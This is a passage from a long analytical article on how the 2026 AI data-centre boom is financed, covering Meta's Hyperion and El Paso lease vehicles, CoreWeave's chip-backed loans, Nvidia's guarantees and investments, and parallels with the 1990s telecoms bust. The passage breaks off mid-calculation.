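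*The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026), an opinion article in Singapore's *The Straits Times*, uses Hyperion to argue that the industry has forgotten a lesson of the 2008 financial crisis about moving risks off balance sheets. Before 2008, banks set up vehicles that bought long-term mortgage investments with money borrowed for a few weeks or months. When lenders refused to renew those loans, many banks had to rescue the vehicles. Hyperion's lenders can't pull out in the same way, because they hold bonds that last until 2049. The comparison works better in another respect, since in both cases a large company backs debts that its headline figures leave out, and investors may notice only when the company has to pay.

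### What Meta gains and what it costs

Meta says the arrangement gives it speed and flexibility. Susan Li, its chief financial officer, said in July 2026 that these partnerships let the company reconsider its computing needs every four years, according to The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre*. That is useful because nobody knows how much computing power AI will need in the 2030s. If demand is strong, Meta can keep the campus for two decades. It can leave if demand shifts to other places or other types of building, and will owe nothing further if the campus has kept its value.

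The structure also leaves Meta more room to borrow in its own name. If Meta had sold the $27.3 billion of bonds itself, its bond debt at the end of March would have been almost 50% higher.

The bonds' repayment dates also match the possible length of the lease. Unlike Oracle's developers, Beignet has no construction loan to refinance when the buildings open. It locked in its interest rate before most of the construction and can repay the bonds from rent. Capacity criticises the debt for lasting about 25 years when AI chips are useful for three to five. This is only partly fair, because the $27 billion pays for buildings and equipment that last much longer than chips. However, the campus will keep its value only if people still want to fill it with new chips in the 2040s and its power and cooling systems suit those chips.

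The claim that Meta shares its risk with others is weaker, because Meta's guarantee starts at about $28 billion, slightly more than the campus will cost to build. If the campus lost value in the early years, Meta would bear most of the loss. The owners would bear more as the guarantee's threshold drops. Capacity writes that the private partner carries this risk, and it does carry some of it, since Blue Owl's funds could lose their equity. Lenders are also exposed if the guarantee fails to cover the debt.

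Meta also pays for its flexibility. In the autumn of 2025, its own bonds due in 2054 were trading at 0.94 percentage points above US government bonds, according to PitchBook, compared with 2.25 points for Beignet's new bonds. On $27.3 billion, that difference is about $360 million a year at first, and it shrinks as Beignet repays the debt. Beignet owes the interest but depends on Meta's rent to pay it. The extra cost is probably somewhat lower, because Meta would have had to offer a wider spread to sell another $27 billion of its own bonds. Meta chose this arrangement even though it could have borrowed more cheaply itself, which suggests that it put a high value on the option to leave, the smaller reported debt, or both.

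### El Paso: the same design at a higher price

In July 2026 Meta used almost the same design for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. BlackRock, which had been one of the largest lenders to Hyperion, took the 80% stake in this project through funds it manages. Meta's announcement (2026) describes the ownership, lease and guarantee. The project's borrower, Sopaipilla Investor, sold $12.55 billion of bonds at a yield of 7.534%, according to Advisor Perspectives' *BlackRock Dodges AI Bond-Trading Flop After Offering Junk Yields* (2026).

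| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Bond sale | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Development cost | About $27 billion | About $14 billion |
| Bonds | $27.3 billion | $12.55 billion |
| Yield at sale | 6.581% | 7.534% |
| Spread over US government bonds | 2.25 points | 2.875 points |
| Final payment | 2049 | 2048 |
| S&P rating | A+ | A+ (preliminary) |
| Expected start of Meta's lease | 2029 | 2028 |
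| Length of lease | 4 years, renewable to 20 | 4 years, renewable to 20 |
| Starting guarantee threshold | About $28 billion | About $13 billion |

Meta has committed to four years of the El Paso lease and has four options to extend, although some reports, including *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ: META) Faces Higher Borrowing Costs* (Prior, 2026), described the lease as a 20-year commitment. In both deals, the guarantee threshold starts slightly above the amount borrowed.

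S&P's reasons for its El Paso rating probably apply to Hyperion as well. It considered the vehicle's credit quality close to Meta's because Meta takes on so much of the risk during construction and operation, but it rated the bonds one notch below Meta because lenders have no direct claim on the campus. Fitch expected to rate the bonds AA-, one notch higher than S&P.

Lenders had nearly the same protection in both deals, but the yield was about 0.95 percentage points higher for El Paso. Roughly a third of the increase came from higher yields on US government bonds and the rest from a wider spread over those bonds. Sopaipilla would have paid about $120 million a year less at Hyperion's interest rate.

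Investors had become more cautious about all AI debt. Orders for the El Paso bonds reached $20 billion, or 1.6 times the amount on offer. The average for bond sales in 2026 was nearly four times. Advisor Perspectives blamed the weaker demand on a flood of very large technology bond sales and a recent fall in the price of existing bonds. Capacity said that Meta's own credit had not worsened and that lenders wanted more compensation for risks specific to the project.

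The change also affected Hyperion's lenders. The new El Paso bonds yielded about 0.4 percentage points more than Hyperion's, which implies a yield of around 7.1% on the older bonds. On the repayment schedule assumed earlier, that means a price of about 95 cents on the dollar. An investor who had bought at 110 the previous October would have lost about an eighth of the purchase price on paper, even though Beignet had not missed a payment. The El Paso bonds did better at first, as their high yield drew in buyers and their spread narrowed to about 2.6 points in early trading.

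The two vehicles together borrowed almost $40 billion, a large sum to leave out of Meta's reported debt. The campuses will cost about $41 billion over several years, but they are a limited part of Meta's building programme, as the company planned to invest up to $145 billion in 2026 alone. Li said that Meta still expects to invest heavily in data centres that it owns. Other AI companies have used special-purpose vehicles with a different kind of security. Apollo and Blackstone, two large investment firms, arranged a $35 billion facility for Anthropic's computing capacity, and Capacity reports that chips back that debt.

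## CoreWeave and Nvidia: loans secured on chips, and suppliers that finance customers

CoreWeave rents out AI chips and pays for most of them with borrowed money. It started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner and is now the best known of the neoclouds, young companies that buy Nvidia's chips and rent out the computing power. CoreWeave has a high-yield credit rating, so borrowing in its own name is expensive. It secures much of its debt on the chips themselves and on the contracts under which customers rent them.

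Nvidia sells CoreWeave the chips, owns some of its shares and has agreed to rent capacity from it. Nvidia also guarantees the debts of other companies that use its products. These ties make it hard to tell how much of the demand for chips would exist without Nvidia's help.

### CoreWeave's debts and income

At the end of September 2026 CoreWeave owed about $46.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. Its third-quarter revenue rose 168% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion, while its interest costs rose from $310 million to $846 million. Interest took about 23% of revenue in both quarters, so CoreWeave's growth had not made its debt easier to service.

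CoreWeave's operating income was $207 million, about a quarter of the interest bill, and the company lost $709 million. Oracle's operating income covered its interest 4.7 times. The ratio somewhat understates CoreWeave's ability to pay interest, because operating income is calculated after subtracting depreciation, which uses no cash in the quarter. But CoreWeave needs the cash this leaves to repay the loans on its chips before the chips become obsolete.

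If CoreWeave repaid the whole $46.9 billion in equal amounts over five years, it would need about $9.4 billion a year for principal and $3.4 billion for interest at the third-quarter rate. The total is almost as much as the $13 billion to $13.3 billion of revenue it expects for 2026. The actual repayments will be less even, because bonds usually fall due all at once while chip loans are repaid gradually. The comparison also understates CoreWeave's ability to repay, because many of the chips have not yet brought in a full year's rent.

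CoreWeave's main answer to worries about its debt is its backlog, the money customers have contracted to pay it. Dina puts the backlog at $132.5 billion, up from $104 billion in June and nearly three times the debt. To earn that money, CoreWeave has to keep building, and it plans to invest $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, about three times its revenue.

A few customers account for most of CoreWeave's business. Microsoft provided 62% of its revenue in 2024, according to its IPO prospectus. In 2025 CoreWeave signed contracts worth up to $22.4 billion with OpenAI and up to $14.2 billion with Meta. It now depends less on Microsoft, but still depends just as much on a few companies continuing to spend heavily on AI.

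CoreWeave's shares fell more than 40% in October 2026 as the company became a focus of fears about an AI bubble, according to trend.at's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026). They rose more than 7% in after-hours trading when the company published its third-quarter results.

### How a chip-backed loan works

Since 2023 CoreWeave has bought many of its chips with delayed-draw term loans. The lenders commit a fixed sum at the start, and the borrower draws it in stages as the chips arrive, so it doesn't pay full interest on money it doesn't need yet. Blackstone and the investment firm Magnetar led the first of these loans, for $2.3 billion in 2023, and another for $7.5 billion in 2024. The interest rate on the 2023 loan was 9.62 percentage points above a benchmark rate. The margin was down to 4 points on a $2.6 billion loan in 2025.

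Suppose a customer agrees to rent $1 billion of chips for five years. CoreWeave sets up a special-purpose vehicle to buy the chips and receive the customer's payments. Lenders provide $800 million, secured on the chips and the contract. CoreWeave provides the other $200 million, some of which may come from the customer, since CoreWeave often asks for part of the contract price in advance. It expected to receive about $9 billion of such prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results.

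The customer's payments then go to the vehicle, which pays its running costs, then interest and principal, and passes what is left to CoreWeave. If the vehicle repays $160 million of principal a year and the interest rate is 7.25%, it owes $58 million of interest in the first year. The contract therefore has to bring in at least $218 million that year after running costs.

The lenders can rely on this income because the contract is take-or-pay, which means the customer must pay even if it leaves the chips idle. If the customer is Microsoft, the lenders are depending largely on Microsoft's credit. In November 2026 CoreWeave was planning another contract-backed loan, which it expected to be rated investment grade although the company itself is rated high yield. Early talks pointed to a yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half what CoreWeave's high-yield bonds were paying. On $1 billion of debt, the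 difference is more than $70 million a year.

That gap explains why CoreWeave does not intend to issue more unsecured debt from the parent company through 2027 "at current yields", as its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, announced with the results. Owners of its existing bonds may have mixed feelings. They will have fewer new bondholders to compete with, but each chip-backed loan gives other lenders first claim on more of CoreWeave's best assets.

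A take-or-pay contract still leaves some risks. The customer normally has to pay only for capacity that CoreWeave has delivered, and CoreWeave rents many of its buildings from developers who may finish late. It cut its revenue forecast for that reason in November 2025. The customer might also go bankrupt, leaving the lenders to rent out the chips again or sell them.

### What the chips are worth if the customer leaves

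The table tracks a $1 billion chip purchase. The borrower repays the loan evenly over five years, and the chips lose either 30% or 40% of their remaining value each year. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| End of year | Owed on an 80% loan | Owed on a 100% loan | Chips' value, losing 30% a year | Chips' value, losing 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 800 | 700 | 600 |
| 2 | 480 | 600 | 490 | 360 |
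| 3 | 320 | 400 | 343 | 216 |
| 4 | 160 | 200 | 240 | 130 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 168 | 78 |

If the chips lose 30% of their value a year, they always cover the 80% loan, though by only $10 million at the end of the second year. They fall $100 million short of covering the 100% loan after one year. If the chips lose 40% a year, they fall short of covering even the 80% loan, by $40 million after one year and $120 million after two.

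Chips lose the most dollar value at the start, while an even repayment schedule reduces the debt by the same amount every year. Lenders can therefore ask for faster repayment. If the borrower repaid the 80% loan over three years, it would owe $533 million after one year and $267 million after two, and the chips would be worth enough to cover both amounts even at the faster rate of decline. But the customer would have to pay much more rent in those three years.

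The lenders lose money only if the contract fails and the chips are worth less than the debt. As at Hyperion, one slump could easily cause both, and lenders trying to sell tens of thousands of chips at once would push the price down further.

### How fast chips are losing value

CoreWeave depreciates its computing equipment over six years. Chips bought for $1 billion would lose $167 million of book value a year, leaving $667 million after two years. If their market price had fallen 30% a year, they would sell for $490 million. Book value is based on how long CoreWeave expects to use the chips, so it is a poor guide to what a lender could recover.

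Companies with similar equipment assume different lifespans for it. In 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years at about the same time. In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against US mortgages before 2008, argued that the large cloud companies were overestimating how long their equipment would last. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

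The depreciation period greatly affects CoreWeave's reported profit. If two-thirds of its 2026 investment goes on computing equipment, as Van Nieuwerburgh estimates for a typical campus, that equipment will cost about $25 billion. A full year's depreciation on it would be $4.2 billion over six years, or $6.3 billion over four. The $2.1 billion difference exceeds the adjusted operating income of $1.275 billion to $1.375 billion that CoreWeave forecasts for 2026.

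Rental prices give better evidence of what old chips are worth, and in 2026 they favoured CoreWeave. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael Intrator, its chief executive, said in August that older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago. Prices for Nvidia's newest chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, were "setting new highs". In November 2025 Intrator had said that a customer renewed a large contract for the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, at within 5% of the original price. A customer would be unlikely to accept those terms if chips lost 30% of their value every year.

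Intrator has an obvious interest in presenting the market this way, but CoreWeave's sales support his account. Its revenue grew by more than $1 billion between the second and third quarters, which would be difficult if customers were refusing to rent its older chips.

His remark in August also implies that rental prices had fallen before they recovered. An H100 cost as much as $8 an hour to rent during the shortage of 2023 and between $2 and $3 by 2025. A fall from $8 to $2.50 in two years is about 44% a year, worse than the harsher case in the table. The typical fall was smaller, because $8 was an extreme price for short rentals and long contracts cost less. Even so, a lender that had to find new customers for its chips in 2025 would have been much worse off than one doing so in 2026.

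How much lenders recover may depend on how long chips remain scarce. When AI companies can't get enough new chips, they will rent old ones, because a slower chip is better than none. A shortage of electricity has the opposite effect, because new chips do more work with the same power, so a company with a full data centre has reason to replace old chips that still function. Evidence from 2026 shows that chips can keep earning well for three years or more in a strong market, but not what they would sell for in a weak one, when lenders would need to sell them.

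### Nvidia's four roles

Nvidia earns most of its money by selling AI chips, and it has started to use that money to finance its customers' growth. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, it had revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, according to its results release. Data centres provided 93% of the revenue. The table lists what Nvidia disclosed in November about each of its roles.

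| Nvidia's role | Amount | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | $107.6 billion | Data-centre revenue in the quarter |
| Investor | $58.1 billion | Purchases of other companies' shares over nine months |
| Customer | $32 billion | Future commitments to neoclouds |
| Guarantor | Up to $118 billion | Promises to cover other companies' obligations |

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in nine months, almost twelve times as much as in the same period of 2025, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). It spent almost as much on these shares as on buying back its own. Nvidia says its investments focus on leading AI developers, companies that finance infrastructure and other private companies. It owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

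Nvidia's $32 billion of commitments to neoclouds are presumably agreements to rent computing capacity. Such agreements can protect a borrower. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia placed a $6.3 billion order with CoreWeave that requires Nvidia, until April 2032, to buy any capacity CoreWeave cannot sell to others. Nvidia can use the computing power for its own research, and CoreWeave's lenders get some assurance that the chips will not sit idle. In January 2026 Nvidia also bought $2 billion of new CoreWeave shares.

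Nvidia's guarantees, at up to $118 billion, are much larger than its orders. Of that amount, $105 billion is for PORTS-Pike, a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI plans to use. 界面's *英伟达披露最高1180亿美元担保敞口，其中1050亿美元涉及OpenAI数据中心项目* (2026) explains that the guarantees take effect in stages as construction proceeds, and that Nvidia had paid nothing under them by 25 October.

Nvidia could afford to pay the maximum of $118 billion, which is less than six months of its net income at the third-quarter rate. But the most likely reason it would have to pay is a collapse in AI spending, which would also make its profits much lower. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, calls Nvidia "double exposed" because it could lose chip sales while its investments fall in value.

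Kisner's phrase leaves out some of Nvidia's other promises. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, and also gives a narrower figure of $390 billion. The $150 billion difference equals the sum of the guarantees and the neocloud commitments, so the $390 billion is probably what Nvidia has agreed to buy from its suppliers. In a slump, Nvidia might have to pay for components it no longer needed while also covering its customers' debts.

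### When a chip maker guarantees the resale price

The Federal Reserve's November report drew attention to guarantees against falling chip values. Chip makers often guarantee what pledged chips will be worth on a later date, 樊 reports, which helps cloud companies and AI developers borrow to buy them. Meta made the same kind of guarantee at Hyperion, but as the asset's user rather than its seller.

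In the earlier example of a $1 billion purchase, with an 80% loan and chips that lose 40% of their value each year, the borrower owes $480 million after two years and the chips are worth $360 million. If the customer has gone bankrupt and the lenders sell the chips, they lose $120 million. If the chip maker has guaranteed a value of $500 million at that date, it pays the $140 million difference and the lenders recover everything they are owed.

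Nvidia can easily afford this on a single deal. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8% in the third quarter. At that margin it would have made a gross profit of $748 million on the original sale, and would still have $608 million after paying the guarantee. It may also prefer paying to having lenders sell used chips cheaply to companies that might otherwise buy new ones.

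A single drop in chip prices, however, could trigger the guarantees on every deal that used the same type of chip. These guarantees are one reason the Fed warned that the large companies may be far more exposed than their recorded debts show, and they are included in its $2 trillion total for guarantees and contract commitments. The Fed's description applies to chip makers in general, and Nvidia's $118 billion is mainly support for one campus, so that figure does not show how many chips have a guaranteed resale price.

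### Following the money through one deal

The PORTS-Pike agreement is circular because Nvidia supports the borrowing for a campus that will buy its products. Nvidia announced its guarantee in August 2026, and OpenAI promised in exchange that the campus would use only Nvidia equipment, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Nvidia also owns shares in OpenAI.

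A simplified example of a $10 billion stage of such a project shows how the money could move. Two-thirds of the money goes on computing equipment, in line with Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, and Nvidia earns its actual gross margin. The other amounts are invented, including the $1 billion that Nvidia invests in OpenAI.

| Step | Who pays | Who receives | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lenders finance the stage because Nvidia guarantees the debt | Lenders | Project company | $10 billion |
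| 2. The project pays for land, buildings and power | Project company | Builders and other suppliers | $3.3 billion |
| 3. The project buys computing equipment | Project company | Nvidia | $6.7 billion |
| 4. Nvidia pays to have the equipment made | Nvidia | Its suppliers | $1.7 billion |
| 5. Nvidia buys OpenAI shares | Nvidia | OpenAI | $1 billion |
| 6. OpenAI pays to use the campus | OpenAI | Project company | $1 billion |
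| 7. The project makes its first payments on the debt | Project company | Lenders | $1 billion |

In this example, the first $1 billion that the lenders receive is their own money, which has passed through the project company, Nvidia, OpenAI and the project company again. Each payment is genuine. Nvidia has delivered equipment worth $6.7 billion and OpenAI has rented a working data centre, but nobody other than these companies and their lenders has paid for any AI yet.

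If OpenAI later earns enough from its customers to cover its rent, the lenders get their money back, the guarantee expires and Nvidia keeps its $5 billion of gross profit. If OpenAI instead stops paying when the project still owes $8 billion, and the campus sells for $4 billion, Nvidia pays the lenders the $4 billion shortfall. If its OpenAI shares are also worthless, Nvidia loses another $1 billion, bringing its total loss to $5 billion, the same as its gross profit on the sale. Nvidia would have reported the revenue and profit some time before the losses.

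The example assumes that the guaranteed debt pays for chips as well as buildings. Land, buildings and power make up only a third of the cost of a campus, so if the debt paid only for those, the same guarantee would support a much larger sale of chips.

Nvidia has limited its risk in the actual deal. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive and finance chief, said in November that the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. Nvidia therefore doesn't have to rescue a project that stalls before then, but it could still lose money if the campus opens and demand is weaker than expected. Technopolis News cites reports that Kress reduced the guarantee from $250 billion, before Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive.

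### Is the demand independent?

Suppliers commonly finance their customers. Car makers lend to their buyers, and makers of aircraft and farm machinery have long helped customers pay. The seller knows what the goods are worth and can often resell them better than a bank could. Telecoms equipment makers also lent heavily to their customers in the 1990s.

Nvidia's defenders can also point to a shortage of computing power. CoreWeave said in August that its capacity was sold out, and Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year. Many of Nvidia's largest customers, such as Microsoft and Alphabet, earn enough to buy chips without a supplier's help. Kress presents Nvidia's financing as a way to remove bottlenecks. She told analysts that some of Nvidia's suppliers might need capital to expand production faster, and that Nvidia looks closely at a customer's strength and plans before helping to finance a data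 centre.

These are good reasons to think that most of the demand is real, but Nvidia's financing differs from a car maker's in two ways. A car maker lends to many buyers whose troubles are mostly unrelated, while almost 90% of Nvidia's guarantees support a single campus. Most car buyers also have wages that don't depend on the car industry. OpenAI and the neoclouds rely on investors and lenders who believe that demand for AI will keep growing, and Nvidia's sales help to sustain that belief.

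Kisner accepts that Nvidia has the cash to make these investments and that shareholders have rewarded it for them, but he adds that a cynic could accuse the company of "generating their own demand". Nvidia has also sought outside money on a larger scale. In August it announced a plan with the investment firms Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield to mobilise $500 billion for AI infrastructure, Fortune reports.

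The problem seems to have a rough limit, judging by Nvidia's own figures. Nvidia invested $58.1 billion over nine months, and its revenue in the two quarters to October alone was $212 billion. Even if customers had spent all of that investment on its chips, it would equal 27% of the two quarters' sales and a smaller share of sales over the full nine months. The true share must be lower still, because some of the money went to companies that don't buy chips.

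Borrowing weakens this argument. If a company can finance 80% of its chips with debt, each dollar of new share capital lets it buy five dollars' worth of chips. At that ratio, $58.1 billion of investment could support about $290 billion of purchases, more than Nvidia's revenue for the two quarters. The actual effect is surely far smaller, because AI developers spend much of what they raise on other things, and many of these customers would have bought chips anyway. But the two estimates are far apart, and published accounts don't show which sales depended on Nvidia's support.

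OpenAI's promise to rent computing power adds to CoreWeave's backlog, CoreWeave borrows against that backlog to order chips, and the order adds to Nvidia's revenue. The critics' strongest complaint is that investors may read these as three separate signs of strong demand, although all of them depend on OpenAI's ability to pay. Kress says that Nvidia is now taking "a very strong look" at which companies it helps to finance, and Technopolis News expects that this could make credit scarcer for neoclouds and AI developers. If Nvidia's support becomes harder to get and their orders fall, investors will learn how much of the demand depended on it.

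## The 1990s telecoms boom, and whether AI revenue can repay the debt

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to build networks for internet traffic that they expected within a few years. The traffic took longer to arrive, and many of their lenders lost most of their money. In its November report, the Federal Reserve compared AI data centres with this boom. The pace of AI investment may soon exceed that of the telecoms cycle, according to the Fed's analysis, but the hyperscalers' strong cash flow had limited their need to borrow, at least until 2026.

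### Which boom is larger

The Fed's comparison uses companies' cash spending on capital investment, according to *美联储重磅报告：“AI热”正推高资产估值* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press. On a similar measure, Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, finds that AI investment has already overtaken the telecoms boom. Telecoms investment peaked at 1.2% of US GDP (the economy's yearly output) in 2000, while the hyperscalers' investment reached 1.4% in 2025. Analysts expect the hyperscalers to invest about 3% of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029. The housing boom was larger than either, at 6.6% in 2005. Slok is chief economist at Apollo, which arranges financing for AI projects.

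The hyperscalers' total is only a rough guide to AI spending. The Federal Reserve (2026) pointed out in July that the total includes investment unrelated to AI, and that the companies increasingly lease data centres instead of building them. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) instead uses national statistics for computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings. US businesses spent 2.5% of GDP on these in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. That suggests the boom has so far raised this spending by about 1.2% of GDP.

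AI's lead over the 1990s telecoms boom is less clear when the two are compared by debt. The table assumes US GDP of $10.3 trillion in 2000 and about $32 trillion in 2026.

| Measure | Telecoms | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in one year | $121 billion (listed US telecoms companies, 2000) | More than $800 billion (five hyperscalers, projected for 2026) |
| Investment as a share of US GDP | 1.2% in 2000 | 1.4% in 2025, about 2.5% in 2026 |
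| New debt per year, compared with US GDP | About 2.4% (average for 1998–2001) | About 2.5% (2026, at the pace of January to October) |
| Debt built up, compared with US GDP | About 10% (four years of borrowing) | About 3.4% (outstanding in October 2026) |

AI companies are therefore investing much more than telecoms companies did and borrowing at about the same pace relative to the economy, though they have borrowed at that pace for only a year. The debt rows are approximate, because the telecoms figure covers borrowing worldwide and probably includes loans, while the Fed's AI figure leaves out most private lending.

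Companies could soon rely more on debt. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees predicted in January 2026 that planned investment would be too large for companies to fund from their operating cash flow. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the whole US build-out to cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. That would exceed the canal, railway, electrification, highway and telecoms booms.

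### Too much fibre

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened US local telephone markets to competition just as households were starting to use the web. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) traces the boom to these changes in regulation and technology, which also made demand very hard to predict. Executives at WorldCom, a long-distance and internet company, said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over four years, the first rate would multiply traffic by about 25,000 and the second by 16.

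Listed US telecoms companies increased their yearly investment from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. Telecoms companies issued about 15% of new US high-yield bonds in 1997 and close to half by 2000. Many of them built duplicate networks in the same places. In an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Gerena describes companies in Washington, D.C., laying fibre beside cables that others had laid a month earlier. The mayor eventually stopped them from digging up the streets.

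By 2002 only about 2.7% of US fibre was in use. That figure overstates the waste, because it makes sense to lay spare strands when digging the trench costs far more than the fibre. But engineers had also learned to send many colours of light down a single strand, which multiplied the capacity of the fibre already in use. Prices for carrying data collapsed, and companies that had borrowed expecting the old prices to last couldn't pay their debts.

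### Suppliers that lent to their customers

Telecoms equipment makers kept their sales growing by lending to their customers. By 2000, Lucent had promised about $8.1 billion of customer financing and Nortel about $3.1 billion. Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company that offered wireless connections to office buildings. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, after Lucent refused to lend it more money.

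When a customer fails, a supplier that has lent it money has to write off the loan and also loses the customer's future orders. By 2002 Lucent's revenue was less than half what it had been two years earlier. Nortel never fully recovered and went bankrupt in 2009.

Lucent's commitments equalled about a quarter of its annual revenue. Nvidia's guarantees of up to $118 billion equal about 28% of its revenue, if the two quarters to October are scaled up to a year. But Lucent's commitments were more than six times its annual profit, while Nvidia could pay the maximum from less than six months of profit at its current rate.

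### What lenders got back

Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 2002. It was the largest telecoms bankruptcy until then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Corporate Debt Drags on Economy*, and the telephone company McLeodUSA followed within days. WorldCom failed in July with about $41 billion of debt. It had hidden its losses by recording ordinary running costs as investment.

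WorldCom's bankruptcy shows the risk of relying on credit ratings. The company had an investment-grade rating in May 2001, when it sold $11.9 billion of bonds in what was then the largest corporate bond sale in US history. It kept that grade until two months before it went bankrupt. Holders of WorldCom's own bonds eventually received about 36 cents on the dollar, in new bonds and shares.

Many lenders to weaker companies did worse. About 12.8% of US high-yield bonds defaulted in 2002, according to Edward Altman of New York University, and the defaulted bonds traded at about 25 cents on the dollar. An investor in the whole market would have lost almost 10% of their money to defaults that year. *Wall Street's AI Borrowing Binge Looks Like the Telecom Boom* (Thoelcke, 2026) emphasises that lenders collected first. Shareholders come last in a bankruptcy, and WorldCom's received nothing.

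### Why the banks survived

Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, reviewed the damage in a September 2002 speech in London, *World Finance and Risk Management* (Greenspan, 2002). Shares had lost $8 trillion in value, but no major US financial institution had defaulted. He attributed much of this resilience to credit default swaps and similar contracts, which had moved telecoms losses from banks to insurers and pension funds. Those investors had little short-term debt, so they could absorb losses without having to sell everything at once.

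The banks had used the swaps to hedge at least $8 billion of their exposure to the energy company Enron and even more of their exposure to WorldCom, according to Treasury & Risk's *hedge this* (2003). The article added that hedging only passed the risk to someone else. Greenspan himself warned that the market was too new to have faced a widespread downturn. When one came in 2008, the insurer AIG had sold so much protection on mortgage investments that the US government had to rescue it.

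Conditions outside the telecoms industry also helped the banks. The Fed cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001. Greenspan noted that homeowners were borrowing against their houses and spending the money, which supported the economy. Slok calls the recession that followed the mildest since the Second World War. An AI downturn in late 2026 would begin in less favourable conditions, because long-term interest rates are high and some Fed officials have discussed a rate increase.

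### How today's borrowers compare

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the largest AI borrowers, are much stronger financially than the telecoms companies were, because they could repay their bonds from advertising, shopping and software even if AI earned less than expected. WorldCom had no comparable second business. The neoclouds and smaller developers look more like the telecoms start-ups, since they borrow at high rates and depend on a market that is still developing.

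AI lenders have worse assets to fall back on than telecoms lenders did. Fibre laid in 1999 could still carry traffic twenty years later, and new equipment at either end made it faster. Most of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment, which may last about five years, so a lender that takes over a data centre after a default can't wait a decade for demand to catch up. But because chips have short lives, a glut of them would clear sooner than the glut of fibre did.

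There was no sign of such a glut in the autumn of 2026. Klein describes a tight supply of AI chips and memory, with suppliers investing more in response, and rental prices for older chips had risen. This is the clearest difference from 2002, when most fibre was unused. Current conditions are weaker evidence about the future, because much of the capacity companies have borrowed to build has yet to open. Efficiency gains could also surprise investors, as they did in telecoms. If programmers could do the same work with a tenth of the computing power, the existing data centres could serve ten times as many customers, and lenders would need demand to grow by at least as much.

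Customers are also more concentrated than in the telecoms boom. Millions of households and businesses used the telephone networks, although telecoms companies also sold capacity to one another, sometimes in swaps that made both companies look busier. OpenAI alone accounts for nearly half of Oracle's $664 billion of contracts, and accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog at the end of 2025. Together, Oracle and Microsoft were counting on almost $600 billion from OpenAI.

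### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was taking in about $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. Its contract with Oracle alone will cost an average of $60 billion a year for five years. Anthropic said in April that its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Annualised figures overstate a growing company's revenue over the past year, but they also go out of date quickly, and both companies' sales were probably much higher by the autumn.

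Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering ever and ended the day valued at about $1.76 trillion, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). Anthropic had reported a net loss of $104 billion over nine months.

That loss would be more than $11 billion a month, but it is unlikely to be all cash. Under US accounting rules, a company may have to record a loss when securities that convert into its shares rise in value, and pay in shares also counts as a cost. Investors who own such securities may record a gain at the same time. The European Central Bank noted in November that Alphabet and Amazon had increased their reported income by revaluing their stakes in Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime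 bubbles'*. The net loss is therefore a poor guide to how much cash Anthropic takes in and spends, which lenders need to know.

The share sale does make Anthropic's landlords and suppliers safer for now, because the company has $81.3 billion more to pay them with. But Greenspan recalled that lending to telecoms companies in the 1990s had also seemed prudent, because their shares were so valuable that they could always sell more to repay their debts. When share prices collapsed, the companies lost that option just as they needed it.

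Cloud companies' sales are another test of whether AI revenue can repay the debt. Amazon's cloud revenue was 39% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, an increase of about $13 billion, or $52 billion at an annual rate. Adding this to the AI developers' revenue would count some spending twice. If a business pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $60 of it for computing, the two companies report $160 of revenue, but the customer has spent only $100. Cloud revenue can also grow faster than customers' spending, because the developers pay part of their bills with investors' money.

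### What $1 trillion of data centres must earn

A rough estimate shows how much revenue the debt requires. Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on data centres, with two-thirds going on computing equipment that lasts five years and one-third on buildings and power supply that last 20. Lenders and shareholders together want a return of 7% a year. The yearly payments would be

$667 billion × 0.07 ÷ (1 − 1.07⁻⁵) ≈ $163 billion for the computing equipment, and

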